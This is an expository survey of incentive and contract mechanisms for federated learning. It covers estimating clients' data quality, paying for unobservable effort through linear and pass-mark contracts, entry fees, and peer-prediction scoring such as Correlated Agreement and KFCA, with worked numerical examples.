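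Before rescaling, a client's score doesn't depend on its own reports. But the final scores add up to a fixed total, so a client can raise its own score by lowering everyone else's. If C reported zero for both of its measurements, its score would rise from 8.75 to 15.5. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest using medians instead of averages, or screening out abnormal reports.

### Checking quality with a small sample

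Capitaine and colleagues measure the quality of a client's data before training by θ, the largest gap between a model's error on those data and its error on the target task. Clients that declare their own θ exaggerate the quality of their data, so the server estimates θ from a sample of each client's data, and clients decide only whether to join.

This example uses the constants from the earlier one, in which a client alone would collect 99 examples. Client D has a θ of 0.010 and client E has a θ of 0.014. The sample the server requests must be small enough that no client would stay out to avoid supplying it. Here the limit is 99 minus 10,000 times the range of possible θ, or 59 examples if every client's θ is between 0.010 and 0.014. If the range were 0.01 or more, the server couldn't request a sample. In this example, it requests 30 examples.

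For a task with two classes, the server then flips every label in the client's sample and trains one classifier on the flipped sample together with correctly labelled examples from the target task. If the client's data resemble the target, a classifier that does well on the target examples must do badly on the flipped ones, so the two error rates add up to about 1. If the data differ, one classifier can fit both sets better, and the sum can be lower. The estimate of θ is 1 minus the lowest sum. For example, if the best classifier gets 12% of the target examples and 78% of the flipped examples wrong, the estimate is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. The same classifier would get 22% of the client's examples wrong with their original labels, 10 points more than on the target.

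The server then sets each contributor's workload, which is an equal share of the total plus 10,000 times the amount by which its θ exceeds the contributors' average. If the equal share is 70 examples, D should supply 50 and E 90. Overestimating a client's θ would make its workload too large and might drive it away, so the server biases the estimates in the client's favour. Suppose each estimate may be wrong by up to 0.001. To set D's workload, the server lowers D's estimate by 0.001 and raises E's by the same amount. It does the reverse to set E's. If the original estimates were exact, D would supply 40 examples and E 80, including the 30 they have already sent. If D's estimate were 0.001 too high and E's 0.001 too low, D would supply 50, which is its correct workload.

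Hu and colleagues build similar leeway into their test of purchased data. If the test rejected any data whose estimated noise exceeded the seller's claim, an honest seller would fail about half the time, so it rejects only data that are clearly noisier than claimed.

Capitaine and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is a Nash equilibrium for every client to join, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The mechanism needs no payments, and clients don't have to know their own θ. But there may be other equilibria, and a group of clients might do better by leaving together. The theorem also assumes that the samples are random, but a client willing to exaggerate its quality could send its 30 cleanest records instead.

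The estimate also has to be precise. With these constants, the guaranteed margin of error for q examples from the client and q′ from the target is at least

1/(q + 1) + 1/(q′ + 1)

For 30 client examples, this worst-case error is more than 0.03, over thirty times the margin assumed above. To allow for an error that large, the server would have to cut each workload by more than 300 examples, which would leave no work to request. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001, it would need about 2,000 examples from the client and as many from the target. The true error may be much smaller, but the mechanism sets its margin by the worst case.

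It would also exclude hospital C's scans from training. A model that fails on every rare patient and no others has an error rate of 10% on the target patients, 0% on A's and 100% on C's. C's error rate differs from the target's by 0.9, so its θ is at least 0.9, while A's error rate differs by only 0.1. Since the server takes data only from the clients with the lowest θ, it would not use C's, though C would still receive the shared model.

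### Keeping the samples private

The mechanism's main difficulty in federated learning is that the server has to see raw examples from every client, which federated learning is meant to avoid. The server also needs labelled examples from the target task. If it could share those with the clients, each client could run the label-flipping test itself, but would then be grading its own data.

*Should We Combine Our Data?* (Haghifam, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how two parties can test whether their data fit together without showing them to each other or to a third party. The parties exchange messages with enough random noise to give each record differential privacy. The test is based on how many mistakes the best classifier of an agreed kind would make on the combined data. With a probability of at least 90%, the protocol returns "match" if that classifier would make no mistakes and "far"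 if it would make at least t. If the number is between zero and t, the protocol may return either answer.

Hospital C does much better on this test than on a distance measure. C's patients are nothing like A's, but the two hospitals match if one classifier can label both groups correctly. Two hospitals don't match if they label the same kind of scan in conflicting ways across enough records. A match doesn't show that the data are useful, since two copies of the same dataset also match. Real records usually contain a few wrong labels, so even careful hospitals fall in the range where the protocol gives no guarantee.

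How much privacy increases t depends on the kind of classifier. For a single cut-off on one measurement, t grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of possible values, so even small conflicts show up. For linear classifiers with d features, t grows roughly with d³. With ten features of 64 bits each, t is in the hundreds of thousands of records at a moderate level of privacy, before constant factors. Haghifam and colleagues also prove that for some kinds of data, no protocol with this level of privacy can prevent t from growing with d. Their results don't cover neural networks.

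Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest a way to get target data without collecting real records. Each client would train a generator with differential privacy and use it to produce artificial test examples, which the server would combine into a common test set. The clients would then supply the test that decides their own scores, and each would gain from examples that resemble its own patients. If the server can't trust clients to produce the examples honestly, it needs one of the methods, described later, that score clients without test data.

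## Paying for effort the server cannot see

The server can use a validation set to measure how good an update is, but it cannot tell whether a low score comes from poor records or skipped training. It therefore has to reward effort by paying for results.

Suppose a hospital can label its scans carefully or carelessly. Careful labelling costs it 10 cents more and produces a model that is right for 90% of the target patients, compared with 70% for careless labelling. If the server pays a flat fee, the hospital will label carelessly and save the 10 cents. If the server has one test patient, it can pay a bonus when the model gets that patient right. Careful labelling raises the chance of the bonus by 20 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 50 cents to cover the extra cost. With a 50-cent bonus, a careful hospital receives 45 cents on average and keeps 35 after the cost of labelling.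 It keeps this much even though the server knows its type, because a careless hospital would also win the bonus 70% of the time.

### Limited liability and risk

The server could recover those 35 cents by charging the hospital that amount to take part. The hospital would then gain 15 cents if the model is right and lose 35 if it is wrong. On average, careful labelling would earn the hospital 10 cents, which just covers the cost of the work, and careless labelling would earn nothing. The server would pay no more than if it could watch the hospital work. *Buying Opinions* (2022) proves a result of this kind for an agent who can be made to pay and is risk neutral, meaning it cares only about its average payoff. Harris and Raviv (1979) likewise found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent.

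Real clients rarely accept such terms. Most contract models therefore assume *limited liability*, meaning that payments to the agent are never negative (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, 2026). Many clients are also *risk averse*, meaning that they prefer a guaranteed 10 cents to a gamble that pays 10 cents on average. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) notes that the two assumptions play similar roles, because both reflect a principal who is wealthier than the agent.

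Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, works out the cost of risk aversion using the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would pay a fixed 1/4 and require an effort of 1. When the owner sees only the running time x, the best contract pays ¼(x + ½)², and effort falls to 1/2. If pay rose faster with running time, the repairman would work harder, but he would also bear more of the risk that the machine breaks down early through bad luck, and the owner would have to compensate him for that risk.

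### Which signals belong in the contract

The same paper asks when a further signal improves a contract. Let x be the test score, y the further signal and e the client's effort. The signal y is useless if the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors,

g(x, y) · h(x, e)

because then, once the server knows x, the signal y is equally likely whatever the client did. Holmstrom proves that in every other case a contract based on both signals can make both sides better off, however noisy y is. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

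A signal can be informative even if the client has no influence over it. In a second version of the repairman example, the machine may also fail because of a part he doesn't maintain. If the owner can tell which part failed, the repairman should earn more for the same running time when the fault was not in his part. A server can treat network outages the same way when an update fails to arrive. It can also compare clients' scores on the same test, since a hard set of test patients lowers everyone's score. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) gives the parallel example of a manager whose pay should depend on how her firm's shares perform relative to those of similar firms.

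Training logs that the client writes itself add nothing, because a hospital that ran one pass can report five.

The principle doesn't determine how much a signal is worth, and signals cost money to collect. Holmstrom points out that the principal can save money by collecting them only after a bad outcome, or at random. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) applies this idea to users of language models, who commit in advance to a rule for when they pay for closer inspection of the output.

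An informative signal may not improve the contract, however, if the server has already decided to use only one form, such as a payment proportional to the score.

### Pay in proportion to test accuracy

Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, study a client that decides how many samples to collect and then delivers a trained model. The expected accuracy on the server's test is

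1 − θ − d/n^p

where n is the number of samples, θ is the lowest error that any amount of data could reach, d reflects the complexity of the model, and p is the rate at which more data help. Each sample costs the client α. The server's payoff is the model's true accuracy minus β times the payment, so β expresses how much it cares about money relative to accuracy.

Under a linear contract, the server pays c times the measured accuracy. The client chooses n to maximise

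c · (1 − θ − d/n^p) − αn

One more sample raises its expected pay by about cpd/n^(p+1). It stops when that equals α, which gives

n = (cpd/α)^(1/(p+1))

The client's choice depends only on expected accuracy, so the server needs only one test example. It pays c if the model gets that example right and nothing otherwise. A larger test set would not change a risk-neutral client's effort, which is an instance of the exception to the informativeness principle. A risk-averse client would still prefer the larger set because its pay would vary less.

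In an example with p = 1, d = 10, θ = 0.1, α = 0.0001 and β = 1, a payment of 0.01 is worth one percentage point of accuracy to the server. A server that could see the client's effort would ask for √(10/0.0001) = 316 samples and pay only what they cost.

| Terms | Samples | Expected accuracy | Expected payment | Client's profit | Server's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 316 | 86.8% | 0.032 | 0 | 0.837 |
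| Linear, slope 0.25 | 158 | 83.7% | 0.209 | 0.193 | 0.628 |
| Linear, slope 0.071 | 84 | 78.1% | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.726 |

The slope of 0.25 comes from a theorem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if samples are cheap enough, a slope of

c = 1 / [β(p + 1)^((p+1)/p)]

earns the server a fraction 1 − 1/(p + 1)^((p+1)/p) of its first-best payoff. For p = 1 the slope is 1/4 and the fraction is 75%, which is how 0.837 becomes 0.628. The fraction is 70% for p = 1/2, and as p approaches zero it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which is the guarantee for all values of p.

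### Why the guaranteed slope is not the best one

With a slope of 0.25, the server pays 0.209 for samples that cost the client 0.016. Most of that payment rewards accuracy the client could have reached with far less data. Lowering the slope to 0.071 reduces accuracy by 5.5 percentage points but reduces the payment by the equivalent of 15.4 points. With a single test example and limited liability, no contract can do better, because there are only two outcomes, right and wrong, and Dütting and colleagues note that the best contract is then linear.

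To find the slope of 0.071, however, the server has to know the cost of a sample, the complexity d and the lowest possible error, whereas the guaranteed slope depends only on p and β. If each sample cost 0.002 instead of 0.0001, a slope of 0.071 would no longer cover the client's costs, so the client would refuse. A slope of 0.25 would still earn 0.463, close to the best linear contract's 0.467. At a cost of 0.00324 per sample, 0.25 is itself the best slope. The theorem's slope therefore suits expensive data and is still tolerable when data are cheap.

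With θ = 0.1, the guarantee holds up to a cost of about 0.005 per sample. Above that, the server needs a steeper slope just to keep the client. At the original cost of 0.0001, the guarantee holds for any θ up to about 0.87, so the server can use the same contract on easy and very hard tasks.

Simple contracts are also easier to defend when the server knows little. Dütting and colleagues consider a principal who knows each action's cost and average result but not how results vary around that average. A linear contract then gives the best worst-case payoff. The theoretically optimal contract can change a lot when the assumed probabilities change slightly, and it may pay less for a better result.

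A server can also find a good slope by trial. If the slope is slightly too high, the server loses only the extra payment. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a simulated principal tried 21 slopes over 3,000 rounds with an agent that chose between a smaller and a larger language model. The principal settled on a slope close to the theoretical best. The agent had finished learning and no longer changed its behaviour, but a real client that expected the experiment could slack off early to push the slope up.

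### Paying a bonus above a pass mark

With more than one test example, the server can use the score in a different way. Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, look for the contract that induces a given effort with the smallest maximum payment, because they assume that the server has a fixed budget. If the client chooses between low and high effort, the best contract pays a bonus B for every score that is at least as likely under high effort as under low effort, and nothing for the others. The bonus is

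B = (extra cost of high effort) / (total variation distance)

The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions of test scores are. It ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. In the labelling example, it equals the difference in the chance of passing. The table compares this contract with linear pay, which gives the full amount only for a perfect score.

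| Test patients | Pass mark | Chance of passing: careful, careless | Bonus | Average pay with the bonus | Average pay if linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90%, 70% | 50 cents | 45 cents | 45 cents |
| 10 | 9 | 74%, 15% | 17 cents | 12.5 cents | 45 cents |
| 100 | 82 | 99.5%, 0.5% | 10.1 cents | 10 cents | 45 cents |

More test data makes the bonus scheme cheaper because a careless hospital is less likely to pass by luck. Under linear pay, careful labelling adds 20% of the maximum payment regardless of the amount of test data, so the maximum has to stay at 50 cents.

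The pass mark works like a statistical test of whether the hospital did the work. Saig and colleagues prove that the best bonus contract for two effort levels matches the most powerful test in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic statistical result about choosing between two hypotheses. With ten test patients, the server wrongly fails 26% of careful hospitals and would wrongly pass 15% of careless ones.

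To minimise average pay instead, the server would reward only a perfect score. With 100 test patients, it would have to offer about $3,765 for a perfect result, which a careful hospital achieves once in 37,650 attempts. The average payment would be 10 cents, but even a slightly risk-averse hospital would refuse.

With many effort levels, a single pass mark is still optimal if higher scores are increasingly strong evidence of more data and extra effort has diminishing returns. Saig and colleagues tested this on published learning curves, which record accuracy at different training set sizes, and found that the cheapest contract had a pass mark in more than 85% of cases. Restricting the server to simple contracts generally raised the budget it needed by less than 1%.

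The learning algorithm also affects the bonus. On handwritten digits, a neural network and a set of decision trees both needed about 23,170 examples to reach 94% accuracy, but inducing that effort cost far more with the trees. At 74% accuracy, where both needed 362 examples, the trees were cheaper. The cost depends on how clearly the test scores separate the intended effort from slightly less effort.

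### Setting the bar too high

The server needs much better information to set a pass mark than to set a slope. In the example from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, a server that could measure accuracy exactly would pay 0.0316, the cost of 316 samples, for an accuracy of at least 86.8%, and earn its full first-best payoff of 0.837. If it mistakenly set the mark one percentage point lower, the client would collect 240 samples, and the server would lose 0.01. If it set the mark one point higher, the client would need about 460 samples. These would cost 0.046, more than the payment, so the client would collect nothing and the server would get no model.

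Saig and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their experiments. The server trained on a small pilot dataset, extrapolated the learning curve and set its contract accordingly. Accuracy fell gradually when the server underestimated the curve, but if it overestimated the curve even slightly, clients chose the smallest possible dataset. The pilot was still worthwhile because, with a fixed budget, hiring a client gave the server the equivalent of about ten to thirty times as many examples as the pilot contained.

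Because the test is noisy, the server must set the mark slightly below the accuracy it wants the client to reach, even when it knows the curve. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues argue that the first-best contract is nearly optimal once the test set is large enough. But a client that aims exactly for the mark fails about half the time, so on average it recovers only about half its costs. Their proof compares collecting too little with collecting too much but omits collecting nothing, which is better for the client than either in this example. Lowering the mark slightly fixes this. With 10,000 test examples and a mark of 85.8%, the client collects about 280 samples and the server earns about 0.834.

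A server with 10,000 labelled examples could train this simple model itself. The approach makes more sense for complex models, because they need far more training data than test data. For an error margin ε, the test set grows with (1/ε²) · log(d/ε), while the training set in the standard case grows with d/ε². With a margin of one percentage point and d = 10, that is roughly 69,000 test examples against 100,000 for training, ignoring constant factors. With d = 1,000,000, it is about 184,000 against 10 billion.

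The server may also be unsure how hard the task is. Suppose the lowest possible error is either 0.1 or 0.2 and only the client knows which. If the server lets the client choose between the two first-best offers, a client with the easy task can take the offer meant for the hard one. It then needs only 76 samples to reach the lower accuracy target and keeps a surplus of 0.024. As in the menus for private costs, the server has to leave that client a rent, and it reduces the rent by asking for less accuracy on the hard task.

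### Effort that the test doesn't measure

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that contracts for delegated learning represent effort as the quantity of data and assume every label is correct. A real client divides its time between collecting, labelling, cleaning and training. If the server pays by a test score that reflects only some of this work, raising that pay draws effort away from the rest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of teachers who neglect creativity and independent thinking because they are paid by their pupils' test scores. When important work is hard to measure, weaker incentives or even a fixed salary can be better.

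A hospital paid according to accuracy on a test set of mostly ordinary patients has a similar reason to stop collecting scans of a rare disease. Including more patients with that disease in the test set would help. If the server cannot do that, it should make pay depend less on accuracy, accepting less effort on ordinary scans in exchange for more balanced data.

### When the server can test only the shared model

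So far, the server has tested each client's model separately, which secure aggregation prevents. The server can still pay clients according to the shared model's performance, but every client's pay then depends on everyone's work. Dütting and colleagues describe the best contract for a team whose project either succeeds or fails. Each client that should work receives, if the project succeeds,

its cost of working / the amount by which its work raises the chance of success

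A client whose work makes little difference needs a large bonus, because it would probably collect the bonus without working.

Suppose the server earns 100 cents if the shared model passes a safety test, and working costs each client 2 cents. The project fails if nobody works.

| Clients paid to work | Chance of success | Bonus for each | Server's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3.3 cents | 58 cents |
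| 2 | 80% | 10 cents | 64 cents |
| 3 | 90% | 20 cents | 36 cents |

The server should not hire the third client, even though its work is worth 10 cents on average and costs only 2. Adding it would double the bonuses for the other two, because each client's work would then have less effect on the shared model. With hundreds of phones in a round, the bonuses would exceed the server's whole reward long before every phone had a reason to work. Pay based on the shared model therefore suits small groups of organisations, and even there the server pays more when individual updates are hidden.

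### Adding an entry fee

The contracts above deal with effort alone. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, combine it with hidden data quality. A client pays a registration fee f, trains a model and receives a reward R if the model passes the server's test. The probability of passing is θe. Here θ is the quality of the client's data, measured by how much of the range of possible inputs its examples cover, so a higher θ is better. Its effort e lies between 0 and 1 and costs ce²/2. The client's expected profit is

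θeR − f − ce²/2

The fee doesn't affect effort once the client has paid it. The client chooses effort e = θR/c, and its net payoff is θ²R²/(2c) − f.

Let G be the value of a passing model to the server. If the server knew θ, it would set R = G, so that the client gained the full value of a pass and chose the efficient effort. It would then charge a fee of θ²G²/(2c), which is the client's entire profit. This is the same arrangement as charging the hospital 35 cents.

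Now suppose there are two types, with qualities θ₁ < θ₂ and population shares β₁ and β₂. The server again needs only two of the constraints. The low type must break even, and the high type must not prefer the low type's offer:

f₁ = θ₁²R₁²/(2c)

f₂ = θ₂²R₂²/(2c) − (θ₂² − θ₁²)R₁²/(2c)

The last term is the high type's information rent. It grows with R₁, because a larger reward for passing is worth more to a client that passes more often. Substituting the fees, the server's expected earnings are

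β₁θ₁²(GR₁ − R₁²/2)/c + β₂θ₂²(GR₂ − R₂²/2)/c − β₂(θ₂² − θ₁²)R₁²/(2c)

R₂ appears only in the second term, which is largest at R₂ = G. For R₁, the server balances the value of more effort from the low type against the rent it pays the high type:

β₁θ₁²(G − R₁) = β₂(θ₂² − θ₁²)R₁

R₁ = G / [1 + (β₂/β₁)(θ₂²/θ₁² − 1)]

The high type therefore works as hard as it would at first-best, while the low type works less.

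### The published rule gives too much away

Tian and colleagues give a different solution, R = G(M) for every type, where M is that type's pass mark. This would be right if raising the low type's reward didn't force the server to lower the high type's fee. An example is the case where θ₁ = 0.6, θ₂ = 0.8, shares are equal and G = c = 10, with the same value of passing for both types.

| Terms | Low type: fee, reward, effort | High type: fee, reward, effort | High type's profit | Server's earnings per client |
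|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 1.80, 10, 0.60 | 3.20, 10, 0.80 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Published rule | 1.80, 10, 0.60 | 1.80, 10, 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Second-best menu | 0.57, 5.63, 0.34 | 2.76, 10, 0.80 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| Best single offer with a fee | 1.10, 7.81, 0.47 | 1.10, 7.81, 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.95 |
| Best single reward without a fee | 0, 5, 0.30 | 0, 5, 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

Under the published rule, both types face the same reward and fee, so the menu contains only one offer. Effort is efficient, but the server earns less than it would from a better single offer. With the second-best menu, it earns 17% more than under the published rule. In the simulation by Tian and colleagues, the mistake matters less because the ten types have nearly equal quality, from 0.79 to 0.835. The corrected formula would lower the reward for the lowest type by only about 10%.

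Charging a fee raises the server's earnings from 1.25 to 1.95, and offering a menu adds only another 0.15. Without fees, a menu does little to separate clients, because they all prefer the largest reward. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, prove that under limited liability, a principal that sees only success or failure does best with a single contract, even if agents differ in both ability and cost. If the server observes more than success or failure, it may still be able to sort clients. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, find that a principal can sort agents by requiring different levels of effort, though the worst types then exert even less effort.

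The fee also exposes clients to losses. A high-quality client pays 2.76 and fails 36% of the time despite working as intended, while a low-quality client fails 80% of the time. A hospital might accept this over many rounds, but a phone owner almost certainly would not. In this model, a refundable deposit of 2.76 with a prize of 7.24 would be the same contract but would sound more appealing.

A newer design avoids the gamble by paying for a minimum contribution. In *Blockchain-based Secure and Truthful Entity Participation Scheme in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set a required contribution and a payment for each type of client, and merge neighbouring offers when the budget disturbs their order. In their simulations, clients did best by choosing honestly and making an effort. The scheme doesn't need the noisy test, but it does need a committee to audit contributions.

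### When a 93% model scores 46%

Tian and colleagues report that a model with 93% accuracy on local data scored only 46% on the server's test. The client's examples covered a small part of the task, while the server's test covered all of it. A client that trained hard on narrow data can therefore get a low score, and it may not expect one.

This causes problems whether the pass mark is too high or too low. If the server requires 90% because clients report 93%, all of them fail however much they train on the same data, so clients that understand this do no work. Tian and colleagues therefore set low marks, from 23% for the lowest type to 41% for the highest. But a model with a true accuracy of 46% passes even the 41% mark about 86% of the time on 100 test examples, and almost always on 1,000. If a client can reach 46% with little training, it can collect the reward without doing much work.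 The formula θe also no longer describes the test, since with the published settings it gives the lowest type only a 22% chance of passing a mark of 23%.

An entry fee makes a wrong estimate more harmful. Suppose the mismatch halves every client's chance of passing in the two-type example. Clients that know this reject both offers in the second-best menu, because their expected winnings no longer cover the fees and their effort. A high-quality client that trusts its local score pays the fee, works as planned and loses 2.76 on average. With a single reward of 5 and no fee, both types would still join and the server would earn 0.31.

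Tian and colleagues assigned simulated clients the effort levels that the formula predicts, so the experiments don't show whether the contract would motivate real clients. They compared these clients with ones that all made the average effort, and their method had the highest accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But their method also weighted each client's model by its reward, while the two alternatives weighted all models equally, even though the clients' datasets ranged from 1,000 to 16,000 examples. Standard federated averaging, which weights models by dataset size, would have been a fairer comparison. With one client per type, it would have given the smallest dataset a weight of about 2% and the largest about 27%, while the rewards imply about 5% and 16%.

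Linear pay works better when a mismatch lowers all scores by a similar amount. In the model by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, such a mismatch acts like a higher θ, which doesn't change how many samples the client collects. With θ = 0.54 and the other values unchanged, a client paid at a slope of 0.25 still collects 158 samples, and the server still gets 75% of its first-best payoff. However, those samples would be of limited use, and a higher slope would buy more of the same narrow data. Before it sets a pass mark or a fee, the server should score a few models from clients whose work it can supervise, and let clients try the test on a trial model so that they know what they are agreeing to.

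## Rewarding clients when there is no test data

Under the contracts for hidden effort, the server pays clients for their results on its own test. But a group of hospitals may have no labelled scans that all of them accept as a fair test, and a hospital that supplied some would help to set its own pay. The server can instead use *peer prediction*, a way to score answers without knowing the right ones. It puts the same questions to several clients and scores each client by how well its answers match another client's. Two clients that have both trained on real data will tend to agree, because the correct answer influences both.

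### Agreement beyond chance

The server can't just pay clients whenever their answers match, because they could all answer "healthy" every time without training. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved this problem for crowd workers who sort items into two classes. Their payment rule subtracts the agreement two workers would reach by chance, estimated from the workers' answers to different questions.

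With clients A and B, the server works out a score as follows:

1. It picks a scan that both clients have labelled, called the bonus task, and gives 1 point if the labels match.
2. It picks another scan that A has labelled and a different one that B has labelled, called the penalty tasks. It takes away 1 point if those two labels match.
3. It repeats this with other scans and averages the results.

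The clients must not know which scans will serve which purpose. A client that ignores the scans matches its peer equally often on both kinds of task, so its average score is zero.

Suppose half the scans show a disease, each client labels 80% of all scans correctly, and the clients' errors are independent. A and B agree on a scan if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their labels for two different scans match half the time, so the expected score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

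| What A and B do | Matches on the same scan | Matches on different scans | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| A reports honestly, B answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always answer "healthy" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A reports honestly, B flips every label | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both flip every label | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

When both clients flip their labels, they agree just as often as honest clients do, so they earn just as much under a score based only on agreement.

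If a share π of the scans show the disease, and the clients are right with probabilities p and q, the expected score is

2π(1 − π)(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If only 10% of scans show the disease, two clients that are each right 80% of the time score 0.065, because they would often agree by chance.

### From scores to money

Suppose it costs a client 10 cents to train a model and label the scans for 100 scores. If the server pays β times the average score, an honest client expects to earn 0.18β and a client that does nothing expects to earn zero. The server therefore has to set β to at least 10 / 0.18 = 55.6 cents. Dasgupta and Ghosh drop a factor of 2 when simplifying their version of the formula, so a server that relied on it would set β to 111 cents and pay twice as much as necessary.

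If each score uses fresh scans, an honest client's pay varies by about 4 cents around the average of 10 cents, and it falls below zero less than 1% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score to rule out negative payments, but this would give every client an extra 55.6 cents, even those that did nothing. It's cheaper to pay nothing when a client's average score is negative. A client that answers at random would then earn about 1.6 cents by luck, so the server would have to raise β to about 66 cents.

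Reusing scans creates a different problem for clients that dislike risk. In an example from *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), two questions each serve once as the bonus task and once as a penalty task. A client that always gives the majority answer then scores zero, but an honest client may score less.

Honest work and doing nothing are both equilibria. If no other client trains, a client that does train has nobody to agree with and earns zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that the idle equilibrium disappears if there is even a small chance that a client's peer is a trusted one that always works. The smaller the chance, the higher the payments have to be. If one pairing in ten is with a trusted client that is right 80% of the time, a client that trains while the others are idle expects to earn 0.018β, so β has to be 556 cents.

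### When two labels are easy to confuse

Suppose half the scans are healthy, a quarter show viral pneumonia and a quarter show bacterial pneumonia. Two clients can always tell whether a scan shows pneumonia, but each identifies the kind correctly only 60% of the time. If both report honestly, they agree on 76% of scans, compared with 37.5% by chance, and score the difference, 0.385. If both call every pneumonia "viral", they agree on every scan, compared with 50% by chance, and score 0.5, so they earn more by withholding what they know about the kind.

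Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, trace this to the correlation between labels. For labels a and b, let

Δ(a, b) = P(A reports a and B reports b) − P(A reports a) · P(B reports b)

when both clients are honest. Here Δ is positive for "viral" and "bacterial", since a client that sees one kind has reason to expect that its peer may report the other. *Correlated Agreement*, their scoring rule, therefore gives a point for every pair of labels with a positive Δ, even if the labels differ. Honest clients now score 0.5 in the pneumonia example. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no other strategy earns more than honesty, and that clients that ignore the questions earn zero.

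However, clients that call every pneumonia "viral" also score 0.5, so they have no reason to tell the two kinds apart. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best under Correlated Agreement if no two labels have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations, but "viral" and "bacterial" do have the same pattern.

Related labels are common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other. Paying only for identical grades was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of the questions with more than three.

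### Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement

To use Correlated Agreement, the server has to know which correlations are positive. If it doesn't, it can estimate them from the clients' reports, but then a client that flips its labels can still be rewarded. The server sees that this client reports "ill" when others report "healthy", concludes that those labels are positively correlated, and rewards the mismatch. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, simulated a client that flipped its reports. The client damaged the shared model and still received its full reward.

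Their alternative, KFCA, pays only for identical reports and estimates no correlations. In the two-label example, a lone client that flips its labels therefore earns −0.18. Correlated Agreement would give the same score if the server already knew the correct signs of the correlations, so its weakness comes from estimating them. Shnayder and colleagues had already analysed the KFCA rule as an extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to more than two labels. Witt and colleagues adapt it to federated learning and test it there.

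KFCA also needs less computation than Correlated Agreement. With 100 clients, Correlated Agreement estimates correlations for all 4,950 pairs, while KFCA can compare each client with five peers, for a total of 500 comparisons. Using fewer peers makes the scores noisier.

Under KFCA, clients do best by reporting honestly if Δ is positive for identical labels and negative for all others, which Witt and colleagues call the categorical-world condition. They argue that a server can convert more complicated reports into categories that meet this condition, provided that clients' reports are informative and their errors independent. Their proof assumes that no true state of the world makes two different labels more likely. Viral pneumonia violates this assumption because it makes both "viral" and "bacterial" more likely. The server could merge the two labels, but it would then stop paying clients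 to distinguish them.

### How many clients have to be honest

Since clients that all flip their labels earn as much as honest ones, the server needs an honest majority. If a share λ of the clients flip their labels, an honest client in the two-label example expects

(1 − 2λ) · 0.18

With 30% flipping, an honest client scores 0.072 and one that flips scores −0.072. The honest client still earns more, but the server has to raise β from 55.6 to 139 cents to cover the cost of honest work.

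Witt and colleagues conclude that KFCA tolerates any share of malicious clients below 50% in this setting, but they assume that malicious clients make as many errors as honest ones before flipping their labels. Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, allow attackers to be more accurate. If attackers know every correct label and honest clients are right 80% of the time, an honest client scores 0.18 against an honest peer and −0.3 against an attacker, which lowers the limit to 37.5%. An attacker that enrols under several names counts towards this limit once for each name.

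### Comparing labels or comparing updates

The KFCA-D version compares the labels that clients' models give to a shared set of unlabelled examples. Liu and Wei had already used Correlated Agreement in this way. They trained two networks on 25,000 images each and used each network's labels as the reference for scoring the other. In most tests, a network's score fell steadily as they changed more of its labels, up to half. The scores were less regular on CIFAR-10, the harder of the two image collections, when an attacker also interfered with the reference labels.

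This version can work alongside secure aggregation, because clients can send their labels separately from their updates. But the server then can't be sure that the labels came from the model behind the update, so a client could label the scans with a good model and contribute a useless update.

KFCA-QP scores clients' updates directly. It treats each parameter as a task and the sign of its change, up or down, as the client's report. The server measures two clients' agreement on the same parameter, then subtracts their agreement on different parameters. This requires no shared examples, but the server needs each client's signs, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

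*Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) also scores updates, using correlations estimated separately for each pair of clients. It then weights the updates by these scores instead of by the example counts that clients report. The resulting model was at least as accurate as one trained with federated averaging, and clients gained nothing by overstating their counts.

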